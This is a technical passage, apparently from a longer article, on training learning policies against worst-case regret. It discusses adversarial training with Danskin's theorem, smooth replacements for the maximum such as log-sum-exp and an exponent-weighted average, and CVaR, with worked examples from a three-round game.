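The same difficulty occurs in *adversarial training*, which makes image classifiers resistant to tiny malicious changes in their input. For each training image, the algorithm searches for the change δ, within a size limit, that raises the classifier's loss the most, then takes a gradient step on the altered image. This is a minimum over θ of a maximum over δ, where δ replaces the loss sequence.

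Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this approach standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the image and moves it back inside the limit if a step takes it outside. Their networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small photographs under the strongest attacks they tried. They justified the training step by stating, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that if δ is any maximiser and the gradient there is not zero, stepping against that gradient lowers the maximum, but the (q, r) example is a counterexample to this corollary.

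The flaw is in the last line of their proof. They apply Danskin's formula to the direction +g, where g is the gradient at one maximiser. Since g is one of the gradients being compared, the derivative of the maximum along +g is at least |g|², so the maximum rises in that direction. They then conclude that it falls along −g. That follows for a differentiable function, but at a kink the derivative along −g need not be the negative of the derivative along +g. The formula shows only that the derivative along −g is at least −|g|², and another maximiser can make it positive.

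Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They showed that a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, uses a simpler case in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (2023), the function |x|, which is the maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives the gradient 1, so the descent step goes left and increases |x|. No other step would help, since x = 0 is already the minimum. The policy q = 0.2, r = 0.1 is a more damaging case, because a descent direction exists but neither gradient gives it.

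The corollary does hold for a minimum over δ, since lowering any one of the tied values lowers the minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies combined attacks on inputs and models, contains a correct proof of that version.

Image classifiers seem to have many nearly tied worst cases. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly concentrated, although the altered images were far apart. In *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, Cevher also found that searches from different starting points ended at clearly separate alterations with similar losses.

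### Danskin's descent direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. It applies the convex-hull calculation to a finite sample of bad cases:

1. Run the search from several starting points and keep all the resulting alterations.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted average of these gradients as short as possible.
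4. Divide that average by its length and step against it.

Each training step requires several searches and gradients instead of one of each. The direction accounts only for the sampled cases, so a tied case that the search misses may still get worse.

On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. The networks in this comparison had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the current batch. PGD still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and the researchers had no theoretical explanation for this.

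A later test on text found little benefit. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a film-review classifier with DDi and attacked it by swapping words. Under one attack, its accuracy was 57%, against 18% for ordinary training. However, the DDi classifier was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, so its outputs barely responded to small changes and could not guide the attack. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the confidences to a realistic level before searching for attacks, DDi's accuracy fell to 18%. They traced the overconfidence to step 4, the division by length. Adding that division to ordinary training produced the same illusion of robustness, and replacing it with gradient clipping, which shortens only very long gradients, removed the overconfidence. After the correction, DDi did slightly worse than plain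 PGD training against all four attacks they tried.

In regret training, dividing the shortest vector in the convex hull by its length also discards useful information. The length goes to zero near a smooth-looking minimum or when enough tied gradients balance, so the optimiser could use it to determine when to slow down.

### What subgradient methods guarantee

Cevher remarks in the lecture slides that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. The three-round game suggests a reason. The table below shows descent from q = 0.2 and r = 0.1, with steps of size 0.01 against the gradient of the regret on whichever sequence is worst. The first tie is broken in favour of 111.

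| Step | Sequence used | q | r | Regret on 111 | Regret on 121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 111 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 121 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 121 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 111 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 121 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first step raises the worst-case regret to 0.81, but after five steps it falls to 0.79. The method uses sequence 111 twice and sequence 121 three times, matching the shortest vector's weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and ends at the same point as a single step along (0.2, −0.4). By alternating between the tied sequences, the method averages over several steps, while DDi averages within one step.

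There is a general guarantee behind this when f is convex. Because regret is linear in q and r, or in the full table of probabilities for a longer game, its maximum is convex in them. Let g be the gradient of any worst sequence ℓ* at the current policy x. For every other policy z,

f(z) ≥ R(z, ℓ*) = f(x) + ⟨g, z − x⟩.

A vector with this property is a *subgradient*. In the convex case, the subgradients of f at x form the convex hull of the maximisers' gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on this fact to train against a single maximiser at a time.

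Setting z to the best policy x* shows that a short enough step against g brings x closer to x*, even if it raises f. In the table, the first step cuts the distance to the minimax policy from 0.112 to 0.108 while the worst-case regret rises. With step size α and gradients no longer than G, the squared distance changes in one step as follows:

|x − αg − x*|² ≤ |x − x*|² − 2α(f(x) − f(x*)) + α²G².

Let D be the starting distance. Adding up K steps with α = D/(G√K) shows that the best policy visited is within DG/√K of the minimum. For the starting point in the table, this bound is 0.016 after 100 steps and 0.0016 after 10,000. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many steps, whereas the error of ordinary gradient descent on a smooth convex function falls at least as fast as 1/K.

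A neural network loses this guarantee because f is not convex in θ. Even FTRL loses it, because its regret on 121 is sigmoid(η), which is concave for positive η. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* handles a similar problem by reparameterising a Gaussian model to make its loss convex. For regret, the corresponding change brings back the impractically large table. If each regret is smooth in θ, subgradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate still bring θ near points where the tied gradients almost balance, but the worst-case regret at such a point may be much larger than that of the best network.

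### When the worst case is only approximate

All of this assumes that the search finds a true worst case, which no efficient method can guarantee. In the convex case, if every sequence found has regret within ε of the maximum, the subgradient inequality holds with an extra −ε on the right, and the bound on the final error grows by at most ε.

Without a bound on the search error, the step may be useless. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general form of Danskin's theorem that also covers ReLU networks. This form still requires at least one exact maximiser, and the paper gives an example in which an incorrect maximiser produces a zero gradient, so training stops. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, although training seems to give good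 robustness in practice.

Mądry and colleagues defended the use of local maxima by restricting the adversary to a region where the local maximum is the true one. Danskin's theorem applies within that region, so, except at ties, the step lowers the loss against the restricted adversary, but it may raise the loss against the full one. Suppose a programmer trains FTRL with the weak search described earlier, which stalls at 121 when η = 1.1. Lowering η reduces regret on 121 but increases it on 111, the true worst case, so every training step lowers η when it should raise it. Once η reaches about 1.04, the search starts to find 111 and training raises η again, so η hovers around that value. Just above it, the search finds a worst-case regret of 0.74, while the true figure is 0.87 and the lowest attainable with FTRL is 0.785.

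## A loss that averages sampled regrets with weights towards the largest

Training on the single worst loss sequence requires a search that may fail, and it produces conflicting gradients near the best policy. Park and colleagues instead draw a few loss sequences at random, compute the network's regret on each, and minimise an average that gives larger regrets more weight.

### The formula

Write Rⱼ for the regret on the jth sampled sequence. The regret-loss is

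L(θ, k, N) = E[ Σⱼ f(Rⱼ, k) h(Rⱼ) / Σⱼ f(Rⱼ, k) ],

where both sums run from j = 1 to N. One evaluation goes as follows:

1. Draw N loss sequences from a fixed distribution. Park and colleagues let each loss lie between −B and B and assume a continuous distribution that covers this whole range, because the loss cannot respond to sequences that never come up.
2. Run the network on each sequence.
3. Compute each regret Rⱼ.
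4. Give sequence j the weight f(Rⱼ, k), which increases with regret. The sharpness k controls how steeply.
5. Take the weighted average of the values h(Rⱼ).
6. Repeat with fresh groups of N sequences and take the plain mean over groups, which estimates the expectation E.

With exponential weights, f = exp(kR), the training loop is:

```
repeat until training ends:
    for s = 1 to M:                       # M groups
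        for j = 1 to N:                   # N sequences in each group
            draw losses ℓ[1], ..., ℓ[T]
            cost = 0
            for t = 1 to T:
                p = network(θ, ℓ[1], ..., ℓ[t-1])
                cost = cost + dot(ℓ[t], p)
            total = ℓ[1] + ... + ℓ[T]     # one total per action
            R[j] = cost - min(total)
        m = max(R)
        for j = 1 to N:
            u[j] = exp(k * (R[j] - m))
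        S[s] = sum(u[j] * h(R[j])) / sum(u[j])
    loss = mean(S)
    θ = θ - α * gradient(loss, θ)
```

Subtracting the largest regret m from every exponent leaves the weights unchanged and prevents numerical overflow.

The sample count N is the number of sequences in a group whose regrets are weighted against each other, and it can be smaller than the batch size. A batch of 512 sequences can form 512 groups of one or a single group of 512. Groups of one give an ordinary mean, because the weights only compare sequences within a group. In a single group, the largest of all 512 regrets can dominate the loss.

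### The choice of h and f

The function h determines what the loss averages. Park and colleagues require it to be non-negative with a continuous derivative. The simplest choice, h(x) = x, breaks the first condition because regret can be negative, but adding a large enough constant fixes this without changing the gradient. Squaring the regret emphasises bad sequences more, but it also penalises a network for beating the comparator, because regrets of −2 and 2 have the same square. The function max(x, 0)² avoids this penalty and, unlike max(x, 0), has a continuous derivative.

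The function f must also be non-negative and continuous. As k grows, the ratio of a larger regret's weight to a smaller one's must grow without bound, while equal regrets keep equal weights. Park and colleagues give exp(kR) and R^k as examples.

The power form has trouble with negative regrets. An odd k makes their weights negative, and an even k gives a regret of −3 as much weight as a regret of 3. In experiments that compare different values of N and k, Park and colleagues therefore use max(R, 0) to the power k. This leaves two smaller problems:

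- If no regret in the group is positive, the formula becomes 0/0. In the three-round game, the policy that always backs the action behind has zero regret on four of the eight strings, so with N = 2 this happens in a quarter of groups. A small constant in the denominator avoids the division by zero.
- With k = 1, the weight has a corner at R = 0, so the surrogate itself has a kink where a regret changes sign. With k = 2 or more it does not.

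Multiplying every regret by ten leaves power weights unchanged, but it changes exponential weights as much as multiplying k by ten would. Adding the same amount to every regret flattens power weights and has no effect on exponential weights. Near a typical regret R, power weights with exponent k behave roughly like exponential weights with sharpness k/R.

The average inside the expectation is an established smooth substitute for a maximum when the weights are exponential and h(x) = x. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2017) calls it the Boltzmann operator. *Comparison of Methods Generalizing Max- and Average-Pooling* (Bieder, Sandkühler and Cattin, 2021) uses it in image classifiers to reduce each small block of values to one.

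### The limiting cases

The table gives the surrogate for FTRL in the three-round game at FTRL's best setting, η ≈ 1.295. At this setting, regret is 0.785 on six of the eight strings and 0.645 on the other two, 112 and 221. The surrogate uses h(x) = x, exponential weights and unrounded regrets. Each group contains N strings drawn at random in the first three rows, and all eight strings once each in the last row.

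| Group | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| N = 2 | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| N = 4 | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.784 |
| All eight strings | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.785 |

When N = 1, the only weight cancels with itself, so f and k drop out and the loss is the plain average of h(regret). Park and colleagues use this case, with squared regret, for their exact results on small networks. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) define the regret-loss directly as the expected value of h(regret), without f, k or N. Their theorems and experiments also use squared regret.

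When k = 0, all weights are equal, so the loss is again the average of h(regret) for any N. With h(x) = x, this loss gives no training signal in the three-round game, because every policy there has the same average regret.

Squaring the regret does give a training signal there, even with N = 1. For a policy with parameters q and r, the mean squared regret over the eight strings is

0.75² + (q − 0.25)² + r²/2,

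which is smallest at the minimax policy, q = 0.25 and r = 0. The square penalises differences between regrets, and the minimax policy has none.

This success depends on the coin being fair. Suppose instead that action 1 loses each round with probability 0.9 in the training sequences. Minimising squared regret with N = 1 then gives follow-the-leader, whose worst-case regret is 1. Exponential weights with k = 20 and a very large N instead give q ≈ 0.23 and r = 0, with a worst-case regret of 0.77. The strings on which follow-the-leader does badly are rare under this distribution, but the exponential weights are large enough to outweigh their rarity.

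When k is infinite, each group contributes only its largest sampled regret, so the kinks return wherever two sequences in a group tie for the largest. If the losses are continuous, averaging over many groups smooths these kinks in the expected loss, but the gradient computed from any one group still jumps when a different sequence becomes the worst.

For any finite k, the average cannot exceed the largest regret in the group, and it equals the largest regret when all the regrets tie. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, chose the function because it is exact at ties. They estimate how well patients would do under the best treatment policy, and several treatments may be equally good for the same patient. Log-sum-exp, a common alternative, overstates the maximum in such a tie. Exactness at ties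 also suits regret training, since regrets tend to equalise as a policy approaches the minimax solution.

### The gradient

Take h(x) = x and f = exp(kR), and consider one group. Let Z be the sum of exp(kRᵢ) over the group and A the sum of Rᵢ exp(kRᵢ), so that the weighted average is S = A/Z and sequence j has normalised weight wⱼ = exp(kRⱼ)/Z. Changing Rⱼ affects both sums:

∂A/∂Rⱼ = (1 + kRⱼ) exp(kRⱼ),  ∂Z/∂Rⱼ = k exp(kRⱼ).

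The quotient rule gives

∂S/∂Rⱼ = (∂A/∂Rⱼ)/Z − S (∂Z/∂Rⱼ)/Z = wⱼ [1 + k(Rⱼ − S)],

and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the network's parameters is

∇S = Σⱼ wⱼ [1 + k(Rⱼ − S)] ∇Rⱼ.

The coefficient of each sequence has two parts. The first, wⱼ, is the direct effect of a change in Rⱼ on an average with fixed weights. The second, kwⱼ(Rⱼ − S), arises because a higher regret also increases the sequence's weight. This extra weight raises S if the sequence's regret is above S and lowers S if it is below. The coefficients sum to 1 because the second parts cancel.

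At η = 1.295, with all eight strings in the group, the coefficients are as follows:

| k | S | Coefficient of each string at 0.785 | Bracket for the strings at 0.645 | Coefficient of each string at 0.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.157 | 0.40 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.774 | 0.170 | −0.29 | −0.011 |
| 20 | 0.782 | 0.172 | −1.7 | −0.017 |
| 100 | 0.785 | 0.167 | −13 | −0.000002 |

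The worst-case regret has a kink at this η, but the surrogate with k = 20 has a single slope of 0.016 there. Gradient descent with step size 0.5 never converged when applied to the worst-case regret. On the surrogate, it moves η from 1.2 to 1.311, then to 1.288 and 1.287, where it stays. The worst-case regret at that point is 0.787, which is 0.002 above FTRL's minimum.

For other choices of h and f, the coefficient is wⱼ[h′(Rⱼ) + (f′(Rⱼ)/f(Rⱼ))(h(Rⱼ) − S)], where primes denote derivatives with respect to regret and S is now the weighted average of the h values. With power weights and h(x) = x, the term in square brackets is 1 + k(Rⱼ − S)/Rⱼ.

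### Negative coefficients

With exponential weights and h(x) = x, the coefficient is negative for every sequence whose regret is below S − 1/k. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so such a sequence's term in the gradient pushes its regret up. Whether the regret rises also depends on the other sequences, since they share the same parameters.

For example, suppose k = 20 and the two regrets of 0.645 increase to 0.655 while the other six stay at 0.785. S falls from 0.7822 to 0.7819, even though no regret has decreased and the true maximum is unchanged. The average falls because the two easier strings gain weight while their regrets are still far below it.

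In this game the effect is small. The coefficient of the easier strings becomes negative when k passes about 7.9, reaches its lowest value of −0.020 near k = 15, and then returns towards zero because exp(kR) leaves these strings almost no weight. The bracket keeps falling as k grows, so on its own it overstates the effect.

The upward push stops once the sequence's regret reaches S − 1/k, so it cannot by itself turn an easy sequence into the worst one. However, it can move S further below the largest regret. In a group with one bad sequence and 63 easier ones, this gap can be as large as 2.3/k, and the gradient moves the easier regrets towards the values that produce it. A network trained this way may do worse than necessary on easy sequences without doing any better on hard ones.

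Power weights have the same feature. With h(x) = x, the sign changes at k/(k + 1) of the weighted average. *Power pooling* (2020), a paper on detecting sounds in recordings, has the same threshold. It applies the weights to a model's predicted probability that each short frame contains a certain sound. If a recording is known to contain a bark, training raises the predictions for frames above the threshold and lowers those below it, which is useful because a dog rarely barks all the way through. In regret training, there is no such reason to move low values away from high ones.

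Park and colleagues' experiments use max(x, 0)ᵏ as the weight and max(x, 0)² as h. The coefficient is then negative for positive regrets below √(kS/(k + 2)), where S is the weighted average of the squared regrets. This threshold is 58% of √S for k = 1 and 71% for k = 2.

Asadi and Littman identified a related defect. The Boltzmann operator is not a *non-expansion*, which is a function whose output changes by no more than the largest change in any of its inputs. The maximum and the plain average are non-expansions, but the Boltzmann operator has some negative coefficients and its coefficients sum to 1, so their absolute values sum to more than 1. In reinforcement learning, programs apply such an operator repeatedly to their own estimates of how good each action is. Asadi and Littman constructed a two-state problem where this process has two different fixed points at a sharpness of 16.55, and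 a standard learning algorithm moves back and forth between them. Regret training avoids this failure because it does not feed S back into itself, but the larger coefficients can still amplify noise in the gradient.

Either of two changes removes the negative coefficients. The first is to set k below one divided by the difference between the largest and smallest regret in the group, so that no regret can fall below S − 1/k. The second is to treat the weights as constants when computing the gradient, which leaves only the coefficients wⱼ. This is equivalent to gradient descent on log-sum-exp with the same k.

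### Choosing the sharpness

A larger k brings the surrogate closer to the largest sampled regret but makes it harder to minimise. For FTRL in the three-round game, with all eight strings in the group, the surrogate with k = 5 has its minimum at η = 1.274, where the worst-case regret is 0.791. With k = 20, the worst-case regret at the minimum is 0.787. The surrogate's curvature at its minimum is about 0.1k, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 converges only if k is below about 40. Above that, it overshoots and cycles, much as it does on the unsmoothed maximum, unless the programmer reduces the step size.

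If q and r can vary separately, this trade-off disappears. The eight regrets always average 0.75, and weighting towards the largest raises that average unless all eight are equal. The surrogate is therefore smallest at the minimax policy for every positive k. This is not guaranteed when a network is trained on a less symmetric problem.

A large k also makes training more sensitive to sampling noise. If one sequence has nearly all the weight in its group, the program computes N regrets and N gradients, but the training step depends almost entirely on one of them, and a different draw might have produced a very different worst sequence. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) describes the same weakness in max pooling. If a recording's score is the maximum over its frames, only one frame receives an error signal, so training can easily miss other occurrences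 of the sound. With a plain average, every frame receives an error signal.

A standard measure of this loss is the *effective number* of sequences, 1/Σⱼ wⱼ². It equals N when the weights are equal and 1 when one sequence has all the weight. For all eight strings at η = 1.295 and k = 20, it is 6.2, because six strings are nearly tied.

The same k has a much stronger effect in a longer game. Consider 100 rounds in which a fair coin decides which of two actions loses 1, and a policy that always plays 1/2. Its regret has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 3.0. In a large group of N sequences, the effective number is about 89% of N with k = 0.1 and about a fifth of N with k = 0.3. With k = 1, a handful of sequences have nearly all the weight, however large the group. With k = 20, a sequence whose regret is one standard deviation higher than another's has e⁶⁰ times its weight, whereas in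 the three-round game the same k gave six of the eight strings nearly equal weights.

For exponential weights, k has to be set relative to the spread of the regrets. If regrets grow like √T, k should shrink like 1/√T, and if the losses range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, k should be ten times smaller. Park and colleagues define k as a positive integer, but in a long game even k = 1 may concentrate the weights too much on the largest regrets. Dividing all regrets by a typical value first avoids this problem.

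The right k may also change during training. An untrained network's regrets are widely spread, so even a small k puts most of the weight on the largest. As the regrets become more similar, the same k has less effect. This is a reason to start with a low k and raise it gradually.

Gradient descent cannot be used to choose k along with θ. The derivative of S with respect to k is the weighted variance of the regrets, which is never negative, so minimising S over k would always push k down and undo the weighting. Bieder and colleagues could train the sharpness of their pooling function because they were minimising the classifier's error, not the pooled value. Training the sharpness did not improve accuracy, which was 37.4% on test photographs, compared with about 39.1% for both ordinary maximum and average pooling.

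Park and colleagues compared N = 1, 2 and 4 and powers k = 1 and 2, training transformers of up to four layers with a batch size of 512. A regret twice as large as another gets twice the weight when k = 1 and four times the weight when k = 2, and the squaring inside h emphasises large regrets further. The surrogate is still much closer to an average than to a worst case because each group has at most four sequences.

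## Other smooth replacements for the maximum

The regret-loss can raise the regret on easy sequences because changing a regret also changes the weights in the average. Log-sum-exp, the most common smooth maximum, uses the same exponential weights without this side effect.

### Log-sum-exp

For J cases with regrets R₁, …, R_J, log-sum-exp is

M = (1/k) log Σⱼ exp(kRⱼ).

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most J times that term, so

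max R ≤ M ≤ max R + (log J)/k.

M reaches the upper limit when all J regrets tie. Replacing the sum with a mean subtracts (log J)/k and gives *log-mean-exp*, which equals the maximum when all regrets tie and is otherwise below it. Asadi and Littman call this mellowmax and recommend it over the Boltzmann operator. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) shows that log-mean-exp rises from the average to the maximum as k grows.

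Both versions have the same gradient:

∂M/∂Rⱼ = exp(kRⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(kRᵢ) = wⱼ.

These are the normalised weights of the regret-loss without the extra term. They are always positive and sum to 1, so lowering any regret lowers M.

The bounds also limit what smoothing can cost. Let f be the largest of the J regrets, θ* its minimiser and θ′ the minimiser of M. Then

f(θ′) ≤ M(θ′) ≤ M(θ*) ≤ f(θ*) + (log J)/k.

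For FTRL in the three-round game, with all eight strings and k = 20, the guaranteed error is 0.104. The actual error is much smaller. M is smallest at η ≈ 1.283, where the worst-case regret is 0.788, less than 0.004 above the best FTRL can do. For all binary strings of 100 rounds, log J is 69, so guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would require k to be about 700.

Log-sum-exp is also associative (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024), so combining a with b and then with c gives the same result as combining all three at once. A program can therefore process a large group in pieces. For the same reason, the recursion that finds FTRL's worst-case regret from 5,050 positions gives the exact value of M over all 10³⁰ strings if log-sum-exp replaces the maximum at each position.

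### An adversary who pays to concentrate

Log-sum-exp is itself the solution of a maximisation problem. An adversary chooses a distribution p over the J cases, and

M = max over p of { Σⱼ pⱼRⱼ + H(p)/k },

where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of p. To check this, take logarithms in the definition of the weights, which gives Rⱼ = M + (log wⱼ)/k. Averaging over p and adding H(p)/k gives

Σⱼ pⱼRⱼ + H(p)/k = M − KL(p‖w)/k.

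KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the adversary's best choice is p = w.

Relative to the uniform distribution u, KL(p‖u) = log J − H(p). Subtracting (log J)/k from both sides therefore gives

log-mean-exp = max over p of { Σⱼ pⱼRⱼ − KL(p‖u)/k }.

The adversary maximises expected regret minus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. In the three-round game, with FTRL at η ≈ 1.295 and k = 20, it raises the probability of each of the six worst strings from 0.125 to 0.163 and lowers that of the other two to 0.010 each. This raises expected regret from 0.750 to 0.782, and subtracting the penalty of 0.011 gives the log-mean-exp, about 0.772.

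If the cases come from a training distribution, the objective instead penalises the adversary for departing from that distribution. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) describes this reweighting and identifies it with entropic risk, a standard risk measure in finance. Putting all the weight on a sequence of probability ρ incurs a penalty of log(1/ρ)/k. With fair-coin losses over 100 rounds, this penalty is about 69/k for any sequence.

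### Comparison with the exponent-weighted average

Substituting p = w into the dual form gives the exponent-weighted average S = Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ in terms of M:

S = M − H(w)/k.

Equivalently, S is log-mean-exp plus KL(w‖u)/k. The adversary chooses the same weights in both cases, but S leaves out the penalty. S therefore lies between log-mean-exp and the maximum, which gives it the same error guarantee as M. In reinforcement learning, *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) likewise found that the exponent-weighted average approaches the maximum faster than log-mean-exp does. These are the values for FTRL at η ≈ 1.295, where the largest regret is 0.785:

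| k | Log-sum-exp | Log-mean-exp | Exponent-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.174 | 0.758 | 0.765 |
| 20 | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| 100 | 0.803 | 0.782 | 0.785 |

Being closer in value to the maximum helps a surrogate less than it appears from the table, because adding a constant to the loss has no effect on training. With k = 20, minimising the exponent-weighted average gives a worst-case regret of 0.787, almost the same as the 0.788 from log-sum-exp.

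The two functions differ more in shape. Fix one regret at 0 and let another be x. Then

M = (1/k) log(1 + exp(kx)),  S = x / (1 + exp(−kx)).

Neural networks use both as activation functions, called softplus and swish. Softplus is convex and always rises with x. Swish has a minimum of −0.28/k at x = −1.28/k, so below that point lowering the regret raises the loss. It is also concave wherever x is more than 2.4/k from zero.

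Regret is linear in the full table of probabilities, so if the learner optimises that table directly, M is convex and gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches its global minimum. S has no such guarantee in general. For a neural network neither surrogate is convex in θ, but M is still monotone in the regrets.

Smoothing alone does not make optimisation faster. Approximating the maximum to within ε requires k of about (log J)/ε, and the curvature of M can grow in proportion to k. Plain gradient descent then needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, the same as the subgradient method. If M is convex, accelerated gradient descent, which adds a momentum term, needs only on the order of 1/ε steps.

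Smoothing does help where gradients conflict. At q = 0.2 and r = 0.1, two strings with gradient (1, 1) tie with four strings whose gradient is (−1, 0). M gives all six the same weight, so a step against M's gradient goes roughly in the direction (1, −1). This lowers regret on 121 and leaves it unchanged on 111. The string 111 and its mirror image are now the worst cases and gain weight. With a large k and short steps, their combined weight settles near 0.4, and all six regrets fall together along (0.2, −0.4). This is the direction given by the convex-hull calculation, but the program doesn't need to do that calculation.

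### Networks trained on log-sum-exp

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, use log-sum-exp to train networks that forecast time series and estimate their parameters. Each training batch contains J simulated processes with different parameters and several series from each. The average loss over a process's series estimates its *risk*, or expected loss, and the training objective is the log-sum-exp of these J estimates. They avoid the plain maximum because only one process would supply a gradient in each update, making training unstable. They start with a moderate sharpness and raise it during training if necessary.

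One experiment used series of 16 observations to estimate a smoothing parameter, which sets how quickly a forecast discounts old data. The network trained on log-sum-exp had the lowest maximum error of the five estimators compared, which included maximum likelihood and a Bayesian method. Its mean squared error was 0.038, only slightly above the 0.037 of a network trained on average error and well below the 0.093 of maximum likelihood. The log-sum-exp network's error still peaked at both ends and in the middle of the parameter range, which is plausible near a minimax solution, where several worst cases have equal error.

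Montero-Manso and Scharth also tested the approach on 675 yearly series from M3, a forecasting competition. The log-sum-exp network's largest error was about 85% of maximum likelihood's, but its errors on the easier series were slightly larger. Its advantage over the network trained on average error was smaller. Comparing largest errors gives weak evidence, since the result may depend on one unusual series.

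The target in this work is risk rather than regret. The two are equal when the network estimates the smoothing parameter, because a comparator that knew the parameter would have no error. They differ when it forecasts, because some series are hard to predict even for someone who knows the process that generated them. Log-sum-exp of risks gives these series extra weight even when training cannot improve their forecasts.

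Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, propose the same surrogate for a researcher who chooses which data to collect but cannot control how others use them. Each case is a rule that a regulator or another analyst might apply to the data, and its risk is the researcher's expected loss under that rule. The surrogate's gradient is again a softmax-weighted average of the individual risks' gradients.

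They warn that a program has to estimate the risks by simulation. Since the weights are a nonlinear function of these estimates, the gradient is biased, although the bias vanishes as the number of simulations grows. They did not train a neural policy on this objective. Their minimax experiment had only two decision rules, and they chose the weight between them by trying 21 values.

Regret training avoids this source of bias because a program can calculate the regret on a given loss sequence exactly. The remaining noise comes from sampling the sequences.

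### The average over the worst fraction

CVaR is a target between the average and the maximum. At fraction τ, it is the average regret over the worst τ of cases, so τ = 1 gives the plain average and τ near zero approaches the maximum. It also has the form

CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(R − c, 0)]/τ }.

The best c is the regret level that separates the worst fraction τ of cases from the rest. In the dual form, the adversary can reweight the N sampled cases without penalty, but cannot give any case a weight above 1/(τN).

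This cap limits the effect of a single extreme draw on training. With 512 sequences and τ = 0.1, no sequence can have more than about 1/51 of the weight, so the effective number of sequences is at least 51. With exponential weights and k = 1, the effective number in the 100-round game is only a few.

A drawback of CVaR is that it depends on how often bad cases occur. Suppose again that action 1 loses each round of the three-round game with probability 0.9. Follow-the-leader then has a regret of 1 on 18% of sequences and 0.5 on the rest. Minimising CVaR gives the minimax policy for any τ below 0.36 and follow-the-leader for any τ above it. At τ = 0.5, follow-the-leader has a CVaR of 0.68, lower than the minimax policy's 0.75, even though follow-the-leader has the higher worst-case regret.

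In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) train models to minimise the CVaR of regret in planning problems. The model predicts costs, a solver finds the best plan for those predictions, and regret is the extra cost compared with the best plan for the true costs. They use an example to show why minimising the worst regrets and minimising the worst costs can lead to different decisions. One route always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 5 minutes otherwise. The first route is better on the worst tenth of travel times (30 minutes against 40), but the second is better on the worst tenth of regrets (10 minutes against 25), because anyone taking the first route misses the rare 5-minute trip.

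CVaR has kinks, because a case's weight jumps when it enters or leaves the worst fraction. Mandi and colleagues smooth it by adding an entropy term to the dual form. Before normalisation, case j then has weight

λⱼ = sigmoid(β(Rⱼ − c)),

where β is a sharpness parameter and c makes the weights sum to τN. By Danskin's theorem, the program can treat the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. Smoothing raises the objective by at most 3.25/β when τ = 0.1. This bound does not shrink with more data, so β has to grow with the sample if the smoothing error is to vanish.

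A solver's plan does not change smoothly with the predicted costs, so regret gives no useful gradient. Mandi and colleagues therefore replace Rⱼ with SPO+, an established upper bound on regret that has informative subgradients. They tested the method on planning problems where some choices are good on average but occasionally very bad. In the shortest-path task, certain roads have a tenth of their usual cost 80% of the time and three times their usual cost otherwise. The table gives the mean regret over the worst tenth of 1,000 test cases, averaged over five runs.

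| Task | Trained on prediction error | Trained on average SPO+ | Trained on smoothed CVaR of SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |
| Portfolio | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The smoothed CVaR cut tail regret by more than half relative to ordinary SPO+ on the first two tasks, but SPO+ is a weak baseline there because it did much worse than predicting costs accurately. Compared with the accurate predictor, the gain was 24% on the knapsack task and only 7% on shortest paths, which is less than the variation between runs. On standard versions of the tasks, without the occasional very bad outcomes, the smoothed CVaR performed almost the same as SPO+. On a scheduling task with similarly uneven electricity prices, it cut tail regret by 3% to 5% relative to SPO+, depending on how the program calculated c.

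### Reweighting a finite list of environments

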